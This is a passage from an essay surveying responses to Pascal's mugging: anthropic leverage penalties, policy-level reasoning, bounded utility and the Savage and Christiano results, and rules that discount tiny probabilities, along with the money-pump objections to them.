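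Mennen uses a simpler example to show that linear utility gives you a reason to prefer the self-indication assumption. Suppose the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it can bet on which. In a hundred such worlds, you would expect fifty people to be alone and a hundred to have company. If everyone stakes $2 to win $1 on there being two people, the winners gain $100 in total and the losers lose $100. Someone who adds up everyone's gains and losses should therefore accept odds of up to two to one, as they would under the self-indication assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chances are even, so you should refuse the bet at anything worse than even money.

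The self-indication assumption also has strange results. In a well-known thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the assumption already makes the more populous one a trillion times more likely.

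According to one reader, Hanson accepts the rule. The rule can also count against paying the mugger, because it favours worlds in which 3↑↑↑3 copies of you meet liars. These worlds gain 3↑↑↑3 times as much weight as a world in which one copy gets an honest offer. But this helps only against a promise of about 3↑↑↑3 lives. An honest mugger who could save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would still be worth paying, unless you also consider worlds in which 3↑↑↑↑3 copies of you meet liars.

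A different difficulty arises if the stranger offers to create 3↑↑↑3 happy people. If you refuse, they will never exist, so it is no great coincidence that he asked you. If you pay and he is honest, they will exist, and it is a huge coincidence that you were the one he asked. The self-sampling assumption counts only actual observers, so it implies that he may well be honest if you are going to refuse but almost certainly isn't if you are going to pay. You can keep the penalty by using only the probability that he is honest given that you pay. That is consistent, but it looks as if your choice could affect whether he is a Matrix Lord.

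### Doubt about the rule itself

A reasonable person should have some doubt about which of these rules is right. As an earlier calculation showed, even a one-in-a-million chance that Hanson's reasoning doesn't apply leaves a 1,000-bit story with a probability of about 10^−307. Even a good argument for the self-sampling assumption wouldn't remove the doubt, because an argument can make you almost infinitely certain of its conclusion only if you are already that certain of its premises.

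Solomonoff induction suggests how much doubt to have. To predict what you will see, a program has to simulate a world and then pick out your experiences from it. The part that picks them out works as an anthropic rule. One participant in a related discussion pointed out that the possible rules don't differ much in complexity. They include the self-sampling assumption, the self-indication assumption, and a rule under which you are more likely to be someone with more influence.

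Suppose the rule about influence takes 100 bits more than the self-sampling assumption, which gives it a relative weight of about 10^−30. In a world where one person controls 3↑↑↑3 others, each with influence only over themselves, that person has about half of all the influence. Under this rule you would therefore have about an even chance of being that person. The 1,000-bit story then has a probability of at least about

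10^−30 × 10^−301 × 1/2 ≈ 10^−331.

Multiplying 3↑↑↑3 by this number makes no noticeable difference to it.

This objection doesn't depend on a new kind of victim, and widening the reference class doesn't answer it. A defender could reply that an anthropic rule is part of the prior, so you adopt it rather than assign it a probability. But then the penalty is no longer derived from what is likely to be true, which was the advantage of Hanson's argument over a rule invented to avoid giving the mugger five dollars.

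### Choosing a policy in advance

Mennen thinks someone with linear utility shouldn't ask how likely they are to be the one with leverage. In situations this strange, he recommends updateless decision theory, under which you follow the policy that would have had the highest expected utility before you had any evidence.

A company with a million branches shows the difference. Head office learns that a man in a grey coat will ask one branch for five dollars, and that if this branch refuses, all the others will burn down. Each manager can say the odds are a million to one against the man coming to his branch. Head office doesn't care which branch it is, so it tells every manager to pay if the man asks.

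In Mennen's version there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord, disguised as an ordinary human, approaches one of them and explains his powers without offering solid evidence. If that copy declines to pay five dollars, the Matrix Lord kills all the others. None of the other copies ever experiences or hallucinates such an encounter.

This is extremely unlikely, but the story doesn't say that you are the copy he approaches, so there is no coincidence to penalise. The story's probability depends on its complexity and is nowhere near as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. A policy of paying saves 3↑↑↑3 lives if the story is true, so with linear utility you would choose that policy beforehand. When the stranger approaches you, that may be overwhelming evidence that the story is false, but it makes no difference because you are following the policy you would have chosen.

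A reader objected that Mennen had left out impostors. There could also be a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you and no Matrix Lords, where ordinary liars approach some of the copies. That world is much more likely, and in it a policy of paying would cost an enormous number of copies five dollars each.

Let p be the probability of the world with the Matrix Lord and r the probability of the world with the liars. Each has N copies of you. Suppose that liars approach one copy in 10^10, and that five dollars is worth a millionth of a life. Paying is the better policy if

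p × N > r × N × 10^−10 × 10^−6.

N cancels, which leaves the condition p > r × 10^−16. You should pay only if the shortest description of the Matrix Lord's world is less than about 53 bits longer than that of the liars' world. If it is 1,000 bits longer, you should refuse, whatever number the stranger names.

The reader also noticed that a hole in the sky might change the answer, since very few liars can make one. If only one copy in 10^30 sees such a thing without a real Matrix Lord, the limit rises from 53 bits to about 120. This policy responds to evidence much as the payer in Yudkowsky's second dialogue does, but without assuming that you are a random person.

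### One more world

Mennen accepted the objection but found that it didn't settle the question. With N again standing for 3↑↑↑3, there might be N² copies of you, of whom N each meet a real Matrix Lord with power over N others, while the rest never meet anyone who claims such power. A policy of paying would save N² lives in that world, far outweighing what liars could take from N copies. But it is also possible that there are N² copies and that everyone who claims such power is lying.

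| Copies of you | Who approaches them | What a policy of paying does | Better policy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | one Matrix Lord | saves about N lives | pay |
| N | liars | wastes N/10^10 payments | refuse |
| N² | N Matrix Lords | saves about N² lives | pay |
| N² | liars | wastes N²/10^10 payments | refuse |
| N³ | N² Matrix Lords | saves about N³ lives | pay |

Each row outweighs all the rows above it. At any given population size, the liars outweigh the Matrix Lords because the liars' world is so much more probable, but the Matrix Lords outweigh the liars again once the population grows by another factor of N. The alternation never ends, because another row can always be added for either side.

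Mennen compares this to adding up 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... seems to give 0, while grouping them as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − ... seems to give 1. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. In the mugging the terms also grow, so the swings get larger. Linear utility therefore doesn't determine whether you should pay or refuse.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty together make expected utility converge, because that result concerned what one random person can expect to affect, which stays small however many people there are. A policy affects what every copy of you does, so its total effect grows with the population. Hanson's argument doesn't make the expected population finite, and some possible worlds may have infinitely many people.

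The self-indication assumption has the same problem. Under this rule, the probability that the stranger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest muggers, divided by the expected number who meet muggers of any kind. If both numbers are infinite, the probability is undefined. With a suitable reference class, the self-sampling assumption still gives a probability of around 1/3↑↑↑3. But as the bet on the size of the world showed, it's the wrong rule if you want the largest total.

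The alternation would stop if the value of everything that exists had a fixed total, as in Yudkowsky's picture of a limited amount of reality fluid. Suppose each person has a share of the total and matters in proportion to that share. You think your share is 10^−100, and you value five dollars at a millionth of your life, so five dollars is worth 10^−106 of the total. The stranger can't save more than the total, so you should refuse if the probability that he is honest is below 10^−106, however many lives he promises. If he insists that he controls 3↑↑↑3 times your share, his claim implies that your share is far smaller than 10^−100.

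You could then refuse the stranger at first and pay him after seeing the sky open. A story that takes 400 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 10^−120. Evidence favoring it by 10^15 to one would be enough to make you pay, although you would still be almost certain that he was lying.

Mennen calls this possibility interesting but doubts that it describes our world, because he sees no strong reason to believe that reality comes in limited shares. The universe might be infinite and much the same everywhere, with no place easier to single out than any other. If the shares are only a matter of preference, he finds it hard to see why the same experience should matter more in one place than in another. A reader replied that people already make such distinctions. With a complicated enough program, you could interpret the traffic lights in your city as a mind, but nobody worries about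 that mind's welfare.

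## Would a limit on utility solve the problem?

A bounded utility function would limit the value of anything the stranger could promise. Saving more lives would always be better, but the total value would never rise above a certain ceiling. A fixed amount of reality would also limit what the stranger could promise, but bounded utility doesn't require any assumption about physics. Accepting this limit means rejecting linear utility, the first premise of the argument for paying.

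### How a ceiling stops the mugger

Let the ceiling be U. A promise with probability p is then worth at most p × U, whatever number the stranger names. For example, you could value saving N lives at

U × N / (N + U).

This is close to N when N is much smaller than U, and close to U when N is much larger. In the table, the ceiling U is a trillion lives and the probability of the stranger's story is 10^−20.

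| Lives promised | Value, in lives | Expected value, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| a million | 999,999 | 10^−14 |
| a trillion | half a trillion | 5 × 10^−9 |
| a googolplex | a trillion | 10^−8 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | a trillion | 10^−8 |

If five dollars is worth a millionth of a life, you should refuse all these offers. Suppose the stranger then opens the sky, which multiplies your odds by a billion. The probability rises to 10^−11, so his promise of a googolplex lives has an expected value of ten lives, and you should pay. This change of decision is consistent with Bayes' rule. You still think he is almost certainly lying, but another 37 bits of evidence would bring you to even odds. Because large stakes no longer require a tiny prior, you can also accept the physicist's equations for dark energy on ordinary evidence.

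Limiting both benefits and harms also makes every expected utility converge, a solution that de Blanc's theorem does not rule out. The limits strengthen the earlier replies to the mugger too. With a googolplex lives at stake, a difference of 10^−50 between the probabilities of a rescue and a massacre outweighed everything else. With limits of a trillion lives in each direction, that difference changes the expected outcome by only about 10^−38 of a life, so the nuisance of attracting more muggers matters more.

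### Does refusing reveal a ceiling?

Mennen thinks that nearly everyone has bounded utility, whether or not they admit it. In expected utility theory, a utility function describes an agent's choices. If yours is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, some outcome is good enough that you would pay five dollars for that chance of it. If, at some probability above zero, you would refuse to pay five dollars no matter how good the prize, your utility is bounded by definition.

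A defender of the leverage penalty can say that he never refuses at a fixed probability, because the penalty makes larger promises less probable. Mennen answers by pointing to Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying at a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3. Someone with linear utility would gladly pay at those odds, so Mennen takes the nervousness as an unintended admission that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded.

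That doesn't follow. Yudkowsky may have been nervous because he distrusted the calculation, and refusing implies a ceiling only for someone who maximises expected utility. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a recent essay in defence of bounded utility, points out that you could think saving a billion people for certain is 1,000 times as good as saving a million, and still give almost no weight to a tiny chance of saving the billion. Another reader told Mennen that people don't really have utility functions, bounded or unbounded, and can only try to make their choices more consistent. Mennen agreed, though this reader still favoured a bound because it requires less change to how people actually choose.

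Mennen also gives an example without tiny probabilities. Humanity can either become a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of producing 10^102 such people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble's expected population is 0.1 × 10^102 = 10^101, so with linear utility it is ten times as good as the certain option. Mennen thinks almost everyone would call the gamble crazy.

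One reader answered that people misjudge such numbers because they see exponents of 100 and 102 and feel the outcomes are nearly the same. On reflection, this reader would tentatively take the gamble. Mennen accepts that people often ignore scale when they shouldn't, but he can't believe he ought to risk destroying everything after humanity has won so decisively.

The example has other weaknesses. The gamble will probably kill everyone now alive, which many people think is worse than failing to create new people. And preferring the certain option shows only that extra lives add less and less value, which doesn't require a ceiling. If value grows as the square root of the population, both options are worth exactly 10^50. If it grows as the logarithm, the certain option is much better. But only a ceiling protects against every promise a mugger could make, because even the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3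 is so unimaginably large that a mugger can exploit someone whose utility is logarithmic.

A good argument supports linear utility for ordinary choices. Saving 20,000 birds seems worth ten times as much as saving 2,000, because both numbers are tiny compared with all the birds there are, and almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. Mennen is sympathetic to this argument, but it doesn't show that utility stays linear up to 3↑↑↑3. Someone whose utility has a high limit can still care about how many are helped when choosing between charities.

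### The case from the axioms

Theorems that derive expected utility from simpler rules of preference provide a more formal case for a ceiling. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. An agent who obeys their axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The theorem allows utility to be unbounded, but it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and the mugger's victim has infinitely many to consider.

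The statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1954 and derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) sets out his first six axioms, which yield expected utility for acts with finitely many possible consequences. A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many. Roughly, if you prefer one act to every consequence a second act could have, you can't prefer the second act to the first. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) reports that Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms force utility to be bounded.

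The reason involves the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Suppose gamble G pays 2^n units of utility if the first head comes on toss n. This has a probability of 1/2^n, so each possible value of n adds one unit to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. Gamble H pays twice as much as G however the coin lands. If utility is unbounded, two conclusions follow:

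1. H is better than G, because it always pays more.
2. Every prize that H can pay is finite, and G is worth more than any finite prize. By the seventh axiom, G is therefore at least as good as H.

These two conclusions contradict each other. Savage's system treats every way of assigning consequences to states of the world as an act, so an agent can't avoid the contradiction by refusing to consider such gambles. A ceiling on utility removes the contradiction. If no prize can exceed 2^20 units, G is worth 21 units and H is worth 40. G is then no longer better than H's largest prizes, so the second conclusion doesn't follow.

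The philosopher Vann McGee argued that someone with unbounded utility can also accept a series of favourable bets that guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses his argument as its formal case for a ceiling. A simple version uses the same coin:

| First head on toss | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
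| 3 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |

The first bet has an expected gain of 3/4 × 1 − 1/2 = 1/4 of a unit. The second has an expected gain of 1/8, the third 1/16, and so on. Each bet is worth taking, but anyone who takes all of them loses one unit no matter which toss gives the first head.

Nobody has time to take infinitely many bets, and someone who stopped after the third could win 21 units. McGee thought it would still be surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. A reader of the essay was unconvinced and compared the bets to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ..., which seems infinitely large or infinitely negative depending on how you group the terms. Mathematicians conclude from this that the series has no sum, not that there is a largest whole number.

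### Leaving some gambles out

Wakker thinks the main fault in Savage's axioms is the requirement that an agent be able to rank all acts. He proves a version of Savage's theorem that relaxes this requirement and keeps the other axioms. This version allows unbounded utility for acts with finite expected utilities, such as those whose payoffs follow a bell curve.

*Utility need not be bounded* makes a similar argument by comparing expected utility to the area under a curve. A sine wave that continues forever has no total area, but it would be silly to respond by putting a limit on the real numbers. One reader objected that this is like claiming to have overcome Arrow's theorem, a proof that no voting system can meet certain reasonable conditions, by leaving out the elections that cause trouble. The reader assigns some probability to being in a situation where expected utility is badly behaved,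 and has preferences about what to do there.

This objection is serious for someone with linear utility and a complexity prior, because excluding every act whose expected utility doesn't converge would leave them no acts to choose from.

Unbounded utility causes no trouble if large payoffs are improbable enough. In an example from the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, each planet is worth one unit and the probability that the universe has exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Utility is unbounded, but its expected value is only two units. The essay's author replied that this requires a very strange prior that penalises large numbers.

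### A lottery that is better than itself

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on using a utility function at all. He considers preferences between lotteries and proves that three rules can't all hold:

1. **Antisymmetry.** You never prefer A to B and also B to A.
2. **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, so that you would give up any of them for an even chance of the next.
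3. **Dominance.** If you replace every prize in a lottery with something you prefer, you prefer the new lottery.

Suppose a lottery gives you a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/8 chance of saving 3, a 1/16 chance of saving 9, and so on. Now replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Instead of nothing, you get an even chance of saving 1 life, and instead of 1 life, an even chance of saving 3. Every change is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better.

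But the chance of saving 1 life is now half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of saving 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of saving nobody. This is the lottery you started with, so you prefer that lottery to itself.

The conflict is worse if harms are unbounded too. Consider a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of saving 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. The first two possibilities together contribute 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 lives, and every later pair is also bad on balance. But if you set aside the first possibility, which is good by itself, the second and third contribute −0.75 + 1.125 = +0.375 lives, and every later pair is also good on balance. The same lottery is therefore both worse and better than doing nothing.

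This second proof needs only a weaker form of dominance, which says that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than doing nothing must be worse than doing nothing, and a mixture of lotteries that are all better must be better. Christiano at first found it hard to think of a more fundamental axiom to give up, though he later became more willing to consider giving it up. He thinks the easiest solution by far is to reject unbounded utilities. He suggests that someone who really has unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

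Several readers replied that Christiano's proofs assume you can combine infinitely many lotteries into one that an agent might face. This assumption fails under a leverage penalty. In the first example, the prizes triple at each step while their probabilities only halve. Under the penalty, the probabilities would have to fall at least in proportion to the growth of the prizes, so you could never believe that you were holding this lottery.

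Christiano answers that the preferences are inconsistent even if the lottery never comes up. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A shouldn't be reassured that B will never happen. He also thinks that our real uncertainty about how many happy people exist already resembles the lottery. The penalty makes it improbable that you alone decide the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people. But there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations who all make the same choice, such as whether to eat a sandwich, and their combined stakes would be just as large. Mennen's calculation about policies had the same problem.

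### What a ceiling costs

Near the ceiling, even a vast number of extra lives adds very little utility. Suppose the ceiling is a trillion lives and 10^15 people are already living happily. By the formula above, saving another billion people is worth slightly less than saving 1,000 in an almost empty world. *Why I'm a Fanatic* objects to bounded utility because it can make you indifferent to massive gains.

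Under a limit on utility, the value of a rescue also depends on people unconnected to it. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must let their rankings of options depend on remote events, including those in ancient Egypt. If the limit applies to everyone who has ever lived, then learning that there were more happy Egyptians than we thought means the world is closer to the limit, so saving someone today is worth slightly less.

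You could avoid this by counting only the good you do yourself. But then 1,000 rescuers who each save a billion people would get credit for almost a trillion lives' worth of good, while one rescuer who saves all trillion people would get credit for only half as much.

Kosonen (2022) argues in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that, if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, a ceiling can also favour a choice that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose you can give each of a trillion people 40 happy years, or toss a coin to decide whether they all get 100 years or none. The toss gives each person 50 years on average. With a ceiling of a trillion happy years, the certain option is worth 98 per cent of the maximum and the toss only 50 per cent, so the ceiling favours the certain option even though it gives everyone fewer years on average.

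If you made the same offer to only ten people, the ceiling on utility would hardly matter and you should toss the coin. Each person faces the same choice in both cases, so a reasonable dislike of risking their own lives can't explain why the answer changes with the number of people.

A limit on utility also has to be low enough to help. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a toss of a heavily biased coin. Tails means 50 years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, after which Satan will return with the same offer. The probability of getting heads at least once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, but heads would bring a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal accepts, and the people of Earth almost certainly face a billion years of torture. He would make the same mistake with bounded utility if the limit were high enough.

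A ceiling on utility justifies refusing the man in the alley only if it is below 1/(1,000,000 × p) lives, where p is the probability that his story is true. If p is 10^−301, the ceiling must be below 10^295, so it can still be far above the 10^80 centuries of life that the visible universe might support. But Mennen's own estimate of p was around 10^−15, which would require a ceiling below a billion lives, or about an eighth of the people now alive. With a ceiling of exactly a billion, saving all eight billion people would be worth only 11 per cent more than saving four billion.

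Few people would accept a ceiling that low. Anyone with a higher ceiling still has to argue that the story is less probable than 10^−15, or rely on the possibility of opposite outcomes or on a policy of refusing. These arguments work much better once the stakes have a limit.

### Where would the ceiling come from?

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* thought that a ceiling on utility low enough to matter in practice looked like mere insensitivity to numbers, while one as high as 3↑↑↑3 would make no practical difference. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* places the ceiling well above what humanity can hope for, but not wildly above. Its argument is introspective. When the author imagines a utopia and tries to improve it, each change makes less difference than the last. Someone who cared only about the number of paperclips would never experience this, because each added paperclip would help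 by the same amount.

One reader wondered whether this intuition only reflects how people get used to pleasure, and suspected that suffering might have no such limit. Another pointed out that someone approaching the limit would care less and less about each new thing, ending in a kind of "utility death".

There might be a more principled reason for a limit if duplicates count for less, because adding more people would eventually add little that is new. Mennen imagines that Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one. If an exact copy of Alice is already safe on her way to another planet, he sees this as a reason to save Bob. One reader was torn, because a pig on a factory farm just wants to stop suffering and doesn't care how many other pigs have had the same experience.

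Discounting only exact duplicates would put the ceiling far too high. If each of the roughly 10^(10^15) messages your senses could receive in a century corresponded to a different life worth one unit, a story with a probability of 10^−301 could still have an expected value of 10^(10^15 − 301) lives. Similar lives would also have to count for less, and nobody has a rule for how much less.

Yudkowsky objects to adopting a limit on utility just to escape a paradox. In his answer to McGee, quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post, he wrote, "The utility function is not up for grabs," and added that he loves life without any upper limit. Christiano partly agrees, because whether you have unbounded utilities is a fact about what you want, and you may not be free to reject it. A similar objection applies to choosing a prior to avoid paying the mugger. But that prior can make you deny facts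 about the world, whereas a limit on utility still lets you believe whatever the evidence supports.

### Weighting lives

Dividing a limited amount of reality among lives could provide a ceiling without some of these drawbacks. You give every life a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and multiply each weight by how good that life is. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a finite measure. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, even infinitely many lives have a total value no greater than that of the best possible life. This also requires a limit on how good one life can be, or the mugger could promise a single person an arbitrarily good life.

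The limit is then the value of a world in which every life is as good as possible. If the weights are fixed, a given improvement to someone's life adds the same amount to the total whatever happened in Egypt. The trillion people also get their coin toss, because raising everyone's expected well-being raises the expected weighted total.

The drawback is that equally good lives can count unequally, which troubled Mennen. He adds that nobody can be certain the universe has such weights, so you would still need to decide what to value if it had none. One reader replied that your utility could be linear in a limited universe but not in an unlimited one, because there may be no exchange rate between units of value in the two.

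That reply also bears on a recent argument against ceilings in general. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that if you are unsure which view of risk is correct, the fanatical view will determine what you do. A small credence in unbounded value could then outweigh a large credence in a ceiling, just as the mugger's promise outweighs ordinary doubts. But comparing value across the two views requires a common unit. Without one, unbounded value doesn't automatically determine your choice, but you also can't calculate how much weight to give it.

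## Should tiny probabilities be ignored, or the mugger paid?

Someone who values lives without limit, and who won't claim to be almost infinitely sure that the stranger is lying, has two options left. They can give his story a small probability but treat that probability as zero when deciding what to do, or they can accept fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good.

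### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who introduced the St Petersburg game, wrote in 1714 that "cases that have a very small probability must be neglected". The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this advice in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He complains that people who maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up needlessly poor and "on death's door". He would therefore treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

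Ignoring tiny probabilities has an advantage over the leverage penalty because it changes your decisions without changing your beliefs. Suppose you ignore anything less likely than one in 10,000. On Mennen's figures, the stranger's story has a probability of about 10^−15 before he opens the sky and one in a thousand afterwards. You would refuse at first and pay later, as most people would, without breaking Bayes' rule. You could also believe the physicist's equations for dark energy on ordinary evidence.

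In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), Kaj Sotala looked for a principled threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. People often justify using expected value by pointing to repetition. If you take many deals that each have a 10 per cent chance of paying a dollar, you will make about ten cents a deal. This reasoning fails for a deal that almost never succeeds. Suppose a promise of 10^100 happy lives has a probability of 10^−21, and you accept one such promise every second for the next sixty years. That is about 1.9 billion promises, and the chance that even one would come true is about two in a trillion.

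Kosonen agrees that repetition can't justify maximising expected utility in every case. If the reason for maximising is that it's overwhelmingly likely to turn out best in the long run, that is also a reason to decline a gamble whose payoff will almost certainly never arrive.

Sotala proposes ignoring a deal if you would expect it to reward you less than once in all the times you could make it. He tries this rule on three actions in a life of 1,000 units of time.

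| Action | Time taken | Chance of paying off | Expected utility each time | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10^14 | 10 to the power of Graham's number | 3 × 10^−12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

Always choosing C is therefore best, although B has by far the highest expected utility. But Sotala recognized that a cut-off of one expected payoff per lifetime is too high, because it suggests you shouldn't wear a seat belt. You could lower it to a thousandth of an expected payoff per lifetime, but he had no principle for choosing the figure.

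One reader proposed to make a fortune from people who follow such a rule by running an "Inverse Lottery". Of 10,000 people, 9,999 receive a dollar each and one, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores a one in 10,000 chance will take a ticket, and the organiser makes $10,001 a round. A defender of the rule answered that some threshold must give you the best median outcome over your life. On this view, small risks like car crashes come up often enough to be worth heeding, but a policy of paying muggers will never benefit you.

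### Where the line falls

The proposed thresholds differ enormously. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion and thinks people may set their own, within reason.

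Monton's threshold would let Bostrom's Pascal ignore the mugger, whose claim he gave one chance in 10 quadrillion. Someone who accepted Mennen's estimate of 10^−15 couldn't ignore the mugger on those grounds, because that probability is twice the threshold.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold gives you no protection once a probability is above it. If you value lives without limit and the sky has opened, a one in a thousand chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people is worth more to you than saving everyone on Earth for certain, so you would have to hand over much more than five dollars. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes only the objectionable gambles. If it is 0.00001, any sure good is still worth giving up for a 0.000011 chance of some larger good, which is hardly less objectionable than the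 gambles the threshold excludes.

Near the threshold, small differences in probability matter far too much. The rule might rank a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a chance of creating one life, because the first probability is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold and the second is just above it. The reader who proposed the Inverse Lottery noticed a similar jump for someone who expects to live 80 years. A terrible disaster that strikes every 80.01 years wouldn't matter to this person, but preventing one that strikes every 79.99 years could become the whole purpose of their life. If the disaster is bad enough, phasing the probabilities out gradually only moves the jump from once in 80 years to, say, once in 8,000.

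A vague threshold might make this less jarring, because people are also vague about which long shots are objectionable. But *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, which uses Monton's name for the view, argues that any method of picking out the troublesome small probabilities will either produce fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected utility or lead to circular preferences.

### One risk or a million?

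The rule's result also depends on how you describe the possible outcomes. The same reader of Sotala's essay imagined that eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of getting each of a million diseases. Under Buffon's threshold, you would ignore every disease and eat whatever you liked.

Now describe the same danger as "getting some disease or other". If the diseases are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

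1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

This is far above the threshold, so you should change your diet. But the food and the risks are the same in both calculations, and the only difference is that you have replaced a million short entries with one long one.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects to this dependence on description. He adds that people who ignore improbable states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse.

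One possible repair is to count two outcomes as the same if they are equally good. This works if all the diseases are equally bad, but if you would lose a slightly different number of days to each, there are again a million separate outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give an extreme case in which you will receive some length of happy life, chosen at random between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so you would have to ignore all of them.

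They suggest a better version they call tail discounting. You rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. With slices of one in 10,000, you would ignore only the very worst diseases in the example, and the rest of the 63 per cent would still count. The mugger's rescue would fall within the top slice, so you would refuse him. You would still accept a free lottery ticket, because its tiny chance of a prize breaks the tie with having no ticket.

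### Small risks that add up

Tail discounting doesn't help when each risk falls on a different person or a different person makes each decision. In an example from Kosonen, someone fires into the air at a celebration, which gives everyone a few seconds of excitement. Suppose the crowd numbers 100,000 and each person has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being hit. Under Buffon's threshold, each of them should ignore the danger and welcome the shot, even though there is a 50% chance that the bullet will hit somebody.

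Anyone who ignores small probabilities must therefore deny that a choice that's better for each person is always better overall. A ceiling on utility had the same consequence in the case of the trillion people and the coin toss.

Kosonen's other example is an asteroid that will destroy the Earth unless a defence crew hits it. Suppose a million crews each have an independent one in 100,000 chance of hitting it. If they all fire, the chance that they all miss is only about one in 22,000. But each crew's own chance is below Buffon's threshold, and firing has a small downside, so no crew fires and everyone dies.

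The crews could ask how likely they are to succeed as a group. But then whether a crew should fire depends on how many other crews exist, even if those crews are too far away to influence. Thinking as a group might also bring back the argument for paying the mugger. If a small but fixed share of such strangers are honest, and enough people in enough worlds meet them, somebody will almost certainly be dealing with a real Matrix Lord.

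### Paying for what you could have had free

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a situation in which someone ends up paying for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew beforehand which decisions they would face. Kosonen thinks one money pump may be among the hardest problems for anyone who ignores small probabilities. It arises because combining gambles can push a probability below the threshold at which it is ignored. She published the argument separately in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2024.

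Suppose you ignore the best and worst 2.1 per cent of outcomes. Someone gives you a ticket to draw a random number from 1 to 100. If you draw 96 or lower, you win $1. If you draw 97 or higher, you can either take nothing or toss a coin, losing $1 million on heads and winning $1 on tails.

Before the draw, a plan to toss the coin has a 2 per cent chance of costing you $1 million and a 98 per cent chance of paying $1. You ignore the worst 2.1 per cent of outcomes, so this plan looks as good as a certain dollar. A plan to take nothing pays nothing 4 per cent of the time and $1 otherwise. You ignore only about half of that 4 per cent, so this plan looks worth about 98 cents.

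You therefore prefer planning to toss the coin. But if you draw a 97, heads becomes an even chance and you will refuse to toss it. Because you can predict this, you would pay a cent before the draw to anyone who could hold you to your plan, even though you could have tossed the coin for free.

You could save the cent by resolving to stick to your plan, but you would then accept an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of one dollar, which Kosonen finds untenable. In a modified version, the loss after the draw is almost certain and can be as large as you like. She thinks it's irrational to want to commit yourself to such a toss, even if nobody ever charges you for it.

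Some philosophers would ignore only what they know won't happen. You might claim to know that the stranger won't save 3↑↑↑3 people, just as you might know that your lottery ticket won't win the jackpot. But you can lose such knowledge as you learn more. Kosonen compares a ticket that pays a great prize for guessing all seven lottery numbers with one that pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. You may know that the first will lose without knowing that the second will. If you then learn that you have five numbers right, you no longer know that the first will lose, so a ticket you thought worthless is now worth having. Such shifts make money pumps possible on this view too.

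People who accept fanaticism are also vulnerable to money pumps because, as Kosonen notes, unbounded utilities lead to them. One example is McGee's series of bets, which are each favourable but together guarantee a loss.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

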